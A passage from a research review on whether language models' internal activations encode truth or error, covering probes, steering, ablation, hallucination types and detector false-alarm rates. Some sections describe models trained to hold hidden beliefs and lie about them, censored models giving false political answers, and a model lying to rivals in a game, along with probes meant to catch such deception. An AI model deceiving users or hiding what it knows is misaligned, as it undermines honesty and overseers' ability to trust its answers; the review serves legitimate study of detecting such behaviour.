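Removing 55 of the mixed group's features from Llama cut its average entropy by 75%, from 0.82 to 0.21, but raised accuracy only from 61.9% to 63.0%. Patel and colleagues had chosen these features partly because removing each one did not reduce accuracy. When they ignored accuracy and chose features only for lowering entropy, entropy fell by about the same amount and accuracy dropped by 10.8 points. An intervention can therefore make a model much more certain without making it much more accurate, even though uncertainty and error usually occur together.

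Patel and colleagues conclude that models encode uncertainty and correctness separately, but their evidence for a separate error signal is weak. Features in the error group barely helped predict whether an answer was right. When the researchers divided the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in that group, and most of the others were reclassified as mixed. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the error features may be chance findings.

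Three of the mixed features, from one layer of Llama, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. Answering only the questions that these features predicted the model would most likely get right, about half of the total, raised its accuracy from 62% to 81%. But the entropy of the model's output predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805. The mixed features could also be tracking uncertainty, because even among the confident answers, the wrong ones may have been a little less certain than the right ones.

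### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Perhaps models have an error signal that researchers can bring out with training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The researchers compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

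consistency = 1 − H/log M

where H is the entropy over the M options. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it chooses evenly among them. With four options, the two quantities can differ sharply.

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on the correct option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 on one wrong option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
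| 0.25 on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, a linear probe on the adjusted model's activations reached r = 0.73 on topics left out of training. Part of this gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of words.

Despite the improvement, after training on some medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B still greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions from other medical topics where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Its predictions on those topics correlated more strongly with its consistency (r = 0.94) than with its accuracy (r = 0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its true accuracy was often close to zero.

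On arithmetic the result was the reverse, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. But the arithmetic test was very similar to the training data, since its difficulty fell between levels the model had been trained on. Of the ten models, those trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and general knowledge. More generally, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions tracked consistency.

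The order of learning fits this pattern. On medicine and general knowledge, the models first learned to track consistency, a skill that also worked on new topics. With more training, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the test questions. Yax and colleagues compare this later skill to that of an observer who has watched the model answer similar questions and remembers which ones it gets wrong.

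Because the probe had read the final layer, where the model's preference among the options is already available, Yax and colleagues retrained every model with the probe in the middle layer. The predictions still tracked consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared. So the models can estimate how consistent an answer will be well before they produce it.

Because the training changed the models' weights, a general error signal had more chance to emerge than with an ordinary probe. None emerged, at least in models of this size answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Yax and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the two may then look the same internally. On their account, a model that had firmly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney would predict that it was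 about to answer a question about the capital correctly, unless its training had included that question or a very similar one.

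## Testing the signal on the model's own confident errors

A model that has firmly learned a mistake may produce it the same way it produces a correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations still differ between such mistakes and correct answers.

### One association, two questions

Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in text, so models link the two strongly. Cheang and colleagues point out that this link can produce a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. Their example of a wrong answer is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", when he was born in Honolulu. Their example of a right answer, "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", is also false, because he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. A correct example would be that he taught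 law in Chicago.

They call an error that comes from such a link an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has little information about the subject and fills in an answer of the right type. For example, it might say that Brenda Johnston, a little-known person, was born in Portland.

To sort real errors into these two groups, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then ran each sentence again while blocking attention from the person's name to the later tokens, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and largest if they don't overlap. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

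| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this count, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. The threshold is strict, since it is the average for correct answers and many of those must also fall below it. Some "unassociated" errors probably depend on the name as much as those correct answers do.

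### The same route through the model

Earlier research described three steps in how a model recalls a fact. Early layers add information about the subject to the vectors at its name, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token, and later layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues disturbed each step in turn and measured the effect on the output. The disturbances that affected correct answers also affected associated errors, but they had much less effect on unassociated errors.

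Associated errors also resembled correct answers on other measurements, while unassociated errors differed. In Llama's middle layers, the vectors at the name were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the last-token vectors for different people had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors.

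Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting method made part of this match inevitable. They defined associated errors by attention from the name, so that attention was bound to matter for those errors. They regard the disturbances at the name and at the last token as independent checks, but information about the name reaches the last token through attention. If blocking that attention changes the answer a lot, corrupting the name should change it too.

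The sorting is also more likely to class confident errors as associated. If a model spreads its probability over many possible fathers, blocking the name will probably leave a similar spread. If it puts nearly all its probability on one father, blocking the name can shift the probabilities much more. It is therefore unsurprising that a model's confidence fails to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. The probe results are more informative, because the sorting would not stop a probe from finding a separate truth signal in the activations.

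### Detection scores for the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of error, each on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. The table gives the AUROC on new examples.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
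| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The method in the last row uses only how often people view the person's Wikipedia page, yet it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. Much of the probes' success on these errors could therefore come from recognising obscure names, which the familiarity features in Gemma and Claude also do.

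The best probe could partly distinguish associated errors from correct answers, but not well enough to be useful for flagging errors. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of associated errors in Llama and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the figures were 87% and 8%.

Associated errors are also more common for well-known people. In the third of the data with the fewest page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the third with the most page views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%.

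The researchers next trained Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong while still answering the others correctly. The version trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. The version trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors. The version trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those Llama had originally answered correctly, so it had not learned to distinguish these two groups.

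Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, whether or not the result is true. An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the states also carry some information about truth. The study is limited to short completions about people in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has the right one stored. Simhi and colleagues call this "certainty misalignment" when the model is also highly certain of its wrong answer. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), found that about 20% of a Mistral model's hallucinations in one setting had a certainty above 0.5. When a model makes this kind of error, its activations might still favour the right answer.

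Orgad and colleagues tested this in 2024 by sampling 30 answers to each question and using an error-detection probe to select one. When asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe selected Blaenavon, the correct answer. The table shows the share of trivia questions each method answered correctly.

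| Model's 30 answers | Default answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| One right and one wrong answer, about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, never right | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 53% is striking but hard to interpret. A probe that scored answers by a feature unrelated to truth, such as the sound of the name, and always gave the same answer the same score would be right half the time when choosing between two different answers. The 78% in the row above is better evidence, because chance would give about 50% there too. The overall gain also depended on the model. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the probe's choices were correct 62% of the time, compared with 63% for the default answers.

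The method can't help if the right answer never appears among the samples. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer directly in the activations. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. They called a right answer readable if, somewhere between 40% and 90% of the way through the layers, its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

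The right answer was readable with the logit lens in 23% to 42% of errors, and with a trained probe in 27% to 31%. A control probe trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%, close to the 11% or so expected if the right answer ranked first among nine by chance. So the activations contain information about some right answers that the model fails to give. But the logit lens, a corrected version of it and the trained probe all agreed on only 10% to 16% of errors.

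This is weaker than a signal that the given answer is false. The test doesn't require the right answer to beat the wrong one the model chose, and a researcher has to know the right answer to look for it.

Ruscio and Thompson then studied why the right token lost at the final layer. A token wins if its logit is higher than that of its strongest rival:

margin = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

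The researchers changed the final activations so that the component favouring the right token matched its typical level in successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of errors, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. However, only 30% to 38% of the full answers came out right. When the researchers matched readable and unreadable errors by their initial margin, the edit worked 7 to 16 percentage points less often on the readable ones, so a readable answer is not necessarily one the model was close to giving.

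Changing the prompt's layout gave clearer evidence of stored knowledge. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one layout produced the right answer and another did not. The researchers copied the activations entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful run into the failed one. This made the right token the top prediction 56% to 89% of the time, compared with 0% to 12% when the activations came from a different question. The models had evidently stored these facts, but whether they used them depended on the prompt's layout.

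### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what a probe relies on when it predicts whether a model's answer is correct. They used 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. After training each probe, they blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

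Two further tests supported the division. When the researchers removed the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's scores changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the others. They also replaced the question's subject with another, which should make a correct answer wrong. This reversed the probe's prediction much more often in question-anchored cases. Question-anchored cases also involved more popular subjects, and the model answered them correctly more often.

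The answer-anchored cases are a problem for the idea of a truth signal. "Columbia" is the correct capital for South Carolina but not for Ohio, so a probe output that stays the same when the state changes can't depend on whether the answer is true. The probe may instead be detecting signs that the model is guessing. Long answers that repeat the whole claim would be an exception, because they are true or false on their own.

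The question-anchored cases offer defenders of an internal truth signal more support, because in them the signal depends on how the answer relates to the question. Luo and colleagues also improved detection by using a second probe to predict which kind of case each answer was, then adjusting the attention from answer to question accordingly. In Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. But Cheang and colleagues found that associated errors also draw heavily on the question, and Luo and colleagues' detection scores don't separate these errors from other kinds.

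### Errors that the model did not make

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) report the highest detection scores in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and made 900 more versions in which one step had a wrong result, such as a number ten times too large. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one Qwen model with and without extended reasoning.

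A probe distinguished prompts with a planted error from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, and above 0.91 on types of error left out of its training. The best measure based on the models' output probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. The models without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their answers.

However, the researchers wrote these errors themselves. A model that can do the sum can compare the planted result with the correct one, much as a model that has stored "Canberra" can detect a conflict with a prompt that names Sydney. If the model makes the mistake itself, its own check may repeat the mistake.

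The same probe could not predict whether a planted error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues describe this as a gap between what the model has encoded and what it does. But they trained the probe to detect planted errors, and a new probe trained to predict the outcome might do better. Their definition of failure also matters, because it covers only problems that the model solved without the planted error and got wrong with it. The models without extended reasoning solved just 23% to 31% of the original problems, so most of their non-failures were problems they couldn't solve even without the planted error.

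### How obscure subjects inflate the scores

These studies suggest that probes detect errors well when the model has little information about the subject, or when someone else has put the error in the prompt. They are less reliable when the model gives the same wrong answer again and again.

Tan and colleagues tested this without blocking attention by selecting errors that a model repeated in every sample. On these errors, probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. When they trained a probe on trivia questions and tested it on science questions, or the reverse, its AUROC on repeated errors fell to 0.69–0.79. These scores are better than Cheang and colleagues' results for associated errors, possibly because more varied questions let a probe learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

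Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-14B's repeated trivia errors from 0.85 to 0.93. The second model, Llama-3.1-70B, consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated an error, so it could often supply the missing knowledge. The second probe helps catch errors, but the improvement doesn't show that Qwen's own activations contain a truth signal, and the probe would not help with a misconception that both models had learned.

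A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of errors. AUROC is an average over pairs of a correct answer and an error, so if a share s of the errors is associated,

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on associated errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on unassociated errors)

The table applies this to Cheang and colleagues' last-token results for Llama, 0.69 and 0.93.

| Errors in the test | Share associated | Overall AUROC |
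|---|---|---|
| Least-viewed people | 1% | 0.93 |
| Full dataset | 16% | 0.89 |
| Most-viewed people | 29% | 0.86 |
| Associated errors only | 100% | 0.69 |

The true figures would probably be lower, because the two scores come from separately trained probes. When Cheang and colleagues trained one probe on both kinds of error, AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. The figure for the most-viewed people is especially inflated. In the full dataset, most correct answers concern well-known people and most errors concern obscure ones, so a probe can do well by detecting familiarity. That shortcut is much less useful when everyone in the test is well known.

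Luo and colleagues' results show a similar pattern across benchmarks. An ordinary probe on Llama-3-8B had an AUROC of 0.89 on PopQA, 0.78 on the trivia set and 0.70 on Natural Questions. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so obscurity may not explain the whole gap. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for associated and unassociated errors. Researchers could also compare errors with correct answers about equally popular subjects, so that a probe can't score well just by recognising names.

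## Testing whether the signal guides answers and adds to what the output shows

A model's activations can contain information about truth that the model doesn't use to choose an answer, so researchers change the activations and check whether its answers change. A probe can also be accurate but redundant if the model's output already gives a developer the same information, so researchers compare the probe with the best detector they can build without it.

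### What steering and ablation can prove

Steering replaces the activations x with x + αd, where d is a direction and α sets the size of the change. If d is a truth direction that the model uses, a positive α should make it treat claims as truer. A clear effect shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they depend on it in ordinary use, because a large α can push the activations far outside their normal range. A null result is also hard to interpret, since the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or too small an α.

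Ablation instead subtracts the part of the activations that lies along d, as Stratified INLP does. With d = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues against two inferences researchers often make from ablation: that a large drop in performance is evidence that the model needed the information, and that no drop is evidence that it didn't. Suppose a model stores truth twice, so that a true statement gives (1, 1) and a false one gives (0, 0), and a probe reads the first number. Ablation sets that number to zero, but a new probe can still read truth from the second. If the model's later layers use the second number, its answers won't change, even though they depend on truth. If the later layers use the first number, the answers will get worse, even though the second still carries the information.

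Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. On two such tasks, ablating the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then ablated up to 100 directions one after another, fitting a new probe each time. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy, while ablating the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%. The networks had therefore relied on the information even though ablating a single direction had little effect. A researcher who ablates a truth direction and sees no effect should check whether a new probe can still find truth in what remains.

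It also helps to run the procedure on a case with a known result. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), researchers took 116 prompts that Minerva-7B answered correctly and removed the direction corresponding to the correct word. The right answer disappeared in 99 cases, compared with 3 when they removed a random direction of the same length. This shows that an ablation can be both effective and specific, but it is not evidence for or against a truth signal, because the direction corresponded to a particular word.

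### The early successes

In the best-known early result, Marks and Tegmark (2023) made LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true, and true statements as false, by shifting its activations at the end of a statement along a truth direction. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when prompted to judge whether a statement is true. But a model could use the direction to label "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false and still not use it when a user asks for the capital.

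The same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, which applies the idea to ordinary answers. They used probes to find truth-related directions, then added these to the activations while the model was writing, to make it more honest. Later experiments suggest that a direction that detects a behaviour often fails to control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) note in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* that people often read results like Li's as evidence that any direction that detects a behaviour also controls it.

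### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested the directions that they had extracted from several kinds of truth and lie. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how much steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The 14 directions specific to one kind of statement raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small. If the correct answer starts out 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one, the first raises the ratio to about 1.58 and the second lowers it to about 1.40.

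Steering also had almost no effect on the questions where it would have been most useful, those where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. On the tenth of questions where the model was most confident in the correct answer, the specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. The specific directions worked by lowering the probability of the wrong answer, without raising that of the correct one.

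Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test questions were purely factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which supports this explanation. The general direction might therefore do better on a broader test. But this result doesn't support the idea that Llama uses one general truth signal when it answers factual questions.

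In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of user could recover the secret bit perfectly. But when Gemma-2-9B was steered along that probe's direction, it still lied to the rival in all 1,000 trials at every dose. However, the doses in the main test were at most 8.6% of the typical length of the activations, while Ferrando and colleagues had needed vectors about twice as long as the activations to make models refuse questions. Jayabahu had also trained the model until it lied to rivals every time, so steering might have failed to change its answers even if the model used that direction.

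Steering has also been less useful than simpler methods. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. The models often give false answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have some of the relevant knowledge. The researchers tried several ways to bring it out, including steering along a truthfulness direction. The most reliable were fine-tuning on honest answers about other topics, putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and leaving out the chat format. Across ten attempts per question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model revealed 26% of known facts before fine-tuning and 73% after.

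### A persona that changes the answers by another route

Truth readings and behaviour can change together without one causing the other. In *Social Priors*, researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI assistants as either helpful to others or exploitative. Each copy's truth readings rose for the claims in its own documents, and the copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent less money to people in trust games. The changed readings may have caused the distrust, or the training may have produced both separately.

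Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested directly whether the truth signal causally affects models' answers. Ghosh prompted Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to play a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models accepted between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' scores for these falsehoods also shifted towards "true". If the models' answers depended on the truth signal, removing it should have undone much of the persona's effect.

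It undid between 0% and 13% of the effect. For example, if a persona raised the share of falsehoods that a model accepts from 5% to 65%, undoing 13% of that rise would still leave the model accepting about 57% of them.

Ghosh then tried a probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's scores correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but removing the signal it measured reduced the persona's effect by only 1% to 18%. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when the persona came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. Ghosh concludes that some other feature at the answer position accounts for most of the effect.

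Jiang's objection applies here because the removed directions may not have been the only ones that carried truth, and a second copy of the signal could still have guided the answers. Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and notes that the results cover only linear probes. The results do show that a particular probe's readings can closely follow a model's answers even when that probe's direction has little influence on them, so a developer who tried to correct the scholar by editing that direction would mostly fail.

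### Recognising an invented country without refusing

Galeone and colleagues looked for the same gap in hallucinations about things that don't exist. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", along with similar questions about real places. A probe distinguished invented names from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented names.

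The researchers compared a detection direction with a refusal direction. They built the detection direction by subtracting the output weights for confident opening words, such as "The", from those for cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". They built the refusal direction in the same way from words such as "cannot". The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.12, or about 83° apart. A second detection direction, the difference between the average activations for invented and real names, had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Adding this second detection direction to the activations made the model refuse less often.

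The contrast case was formatting, specifically the extra code markers the model puts around text in JSON, a data format. A single direction in the model's activations showed whether it was about to add the markers, and adding that direction to the activations stopped it every time.

The title overstates the failure of control, because adding the first detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% without causing any refusals on 50 real questions. Galeone and colleagues then rotated this direction 15° towards the refusal direction and tested it on new questions. The refusal rate for questions about subtle inventions, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?", rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. They say this partly bridges the gap between detection and control. But the rotation itself may have contributed little, because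 in the earlier test they used to choose the angle, the rotated direction produced 18 refusals out of 20 and the original produced 17.

The angle between the directions also explains less than it seems to. Galeone and colleagues' two detection directions are nearly at right angles to each other, although both separate invented names from real ones. The cosine was similarly low in a small Llama model that refused every question about an invented name. The researchers acknowledge that the cosine can't predict whether steering will work. In the same Gemma model family, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to unknown names and causes refusals when amplified. So a model may contain many directions that detect the same thing, only some of which affect its answers, and fitting one probe doesn't guarantee finding one that does.

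This study and Ferrando and colleagues' work concern whether the model recognises a name, so their lessons for truth directions are indirect.

### Why probes and answers disagree

If a model's answers don't depend on the direction that a probe reads, the answers and the probe will sometimes disagree. Liu and colleagues give the example "Is Sting a police officer?", to which a model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.70, while a probe scored "no" higher. Sting sang in the band the Police, so the words are closely associated even though the claim is false. The disagreement alone does not show that the model knew the truth and lied.

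Liu and colleagues tested how often that description fits by comparing the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), with those of linear probes. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and statements to verify (CREAK). They also tried a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities. The table shows accuracy, with a dash where averaging didn't improve on the probe.

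| Questions | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were always more accurate, and much of their advantage came from better calibration. It seldom came from confidently contradicting a confident wrong answer. Suppose a model confidently answers 100 hard questions and gets 40 right, while a probe gives every answer a probability near 50% and gets 55 right. The probe is more accurate even though it has no strong signal on any question.

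On SciQ, the probe and the model also did well on different questions, which is why averaging them helped. This suggests that they use partly different information and that the probe doesn't capture everything the model uses to answer correctly.

Only CREAK produced many cases of what Liu and colleagues call "deception". The models' answers there were close to chance, and the researchers used a single prompt format for each experiment, so a better prompt might have removed many of these cases. The probes, unlike the models, had also been trained on labelled examples. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the original probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 on BoolQ. A probe may therefore outperform a model's answers because of its extra training, rather than because it detects information that the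 model contains but doesn't output.

### What activations add to a strong detector

A direction that doesn't guide answers can still help an observer catch errors, as Liu and colleagues' weighted average did. But most studies compare probes with a single simple signal, such as the probability of the answer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline. It combined the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the wording of the question, and signs of uncertainty such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They trained a classifier on these features, then added activations and measured the gain in AUROC.

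They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to recall the standard codes for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The second used multiple-choice questions.

| Task | Model | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling codes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
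| Recalling codes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The first two rows show why a probe's own score can mislead. An AUROC of 0.978 is high, but a developer who already had the baseline would gain only 0.004 by also monitoring activations. Even that gain for Qwen required restating each code as a separate sentence before reading the activations, and without this step it was 0.002.

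The gain also depends on how much of the output the baseline includes. Activations added 0.060 to a multiple-choice baseline that included only the text of Llama's chosen option, but 0.039 to one that included Llama's whole response, which often contained an explanation. With a weak baseline, activations will appear to add information that the output also contains.

These numbers could still understate the value of activations. A baseline of 0.971 can improve by at most 0.029, and the gain of 0.004 is about 14% of that. Llama's gain on the multiple-choice questions is about 17% of the possible improvement, so the two gains are closer in relative terms than in absolute terms.

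The baseline for recalling codes also had an advantage that a detector facing new claims would not have. The same codes could appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were fabricated. For Qwen, the codes alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The task is also a narrow test of truth, because a code that exists but belongs to a different weakness would count as correct.

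### Asking the model to check its own answer

Casademunt and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 90 questions about censored topics. They then asked each model whether its own answers, some of which were false, were accurate, presenting each answer as though another model had written it. The censored models judged their answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship.

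The wording of the request mattered. When the researchers instead asked the models directly whether their last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, the 32B model still did well, though with more false alarms. The 8B model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

They compared these methods with a linear probe trained on 306 pairs of short exchanges. The assistant says the same sentence in both exchanges of a pair, such as "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale," but the user asks for accurate information in one and false information in the other. In Qwen3-32B, the probe did worse than asking the model, and in the 8B model the two did about equally well. The probe takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write out a judgment.

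Casademunt and colleagues see the probe's success as further evidence that the models represent the truth of censored statements. But the true sentence about the blue whale appears under both labels, so the probe must have learned something about the instruction, perhaps a sign that the model is meant to say something false. The researchers also used a few censored questions to choose the wording of those instructions, so the probe's success on such questions was not a pure test of transfer.

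The self-checks are better evidence that the models can distinguish the facts from the approved text, since the models could not otherwise have judged their answers so well. The self-checks also reduce the practical need for a probe, at least for this kind of falsehood. A probe would be most valuable for a model that lies when asked about its answers.

Cooney tested that harder case, where developers would most need probes, with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and lie about them. The two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A language model that read the liars' written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. The test's design partly explains this score, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

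### How many alarms would be right

Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. A detector that catches 76% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones would flag 38 false claims and about 48 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 38 | 12 | 50 |
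| True claims | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

The detector raises about 86 alarms, and only 38 of them (44%) are correct. This is a good detector by the usual standard. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.95.

More generally, if b is the share of claims that are false, t is the share of false claims that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate,

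share of alarms that are correct = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

With the same detector, the share of alarms that are correct rises to 79% if 20% of the claims are false, and falls to 13% if only 1% are. In many test sets, half the claims are false, which would make 94% of the alarms correct, so a detector can look far more reliable in a paper than in use.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. On the same bell curves, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give about 10 false alarms but catch only about 25 of the 50 false claims. The same threshold may also give a different false-alarm rate in another setting. Casademunt and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, which doesn't guarantee a 1% rate on political questions.

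The same arithmetic applies to the added value of activations. If a detector based on the output alone caught 70% of false claims at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would find 35 of the 50 false claims. If adding activations raised the catch rate to 76%, it would find 38, or three more per 1,000 claims checked.

The usefulness of a detector with these rates depends on what is done with the claims it flags. Deleting them all would remove more true claims than false ones. A person who checked the 86 flagged claims against a reliable source would find 38 errors, and would have to check about 760 randomly chosen claims to find as many. The other 12 errors would go unchecked, and would probably include a large share of the model's confident mistakes about familiar subjects, since Cheang and colleagues found that probes detect those least well.
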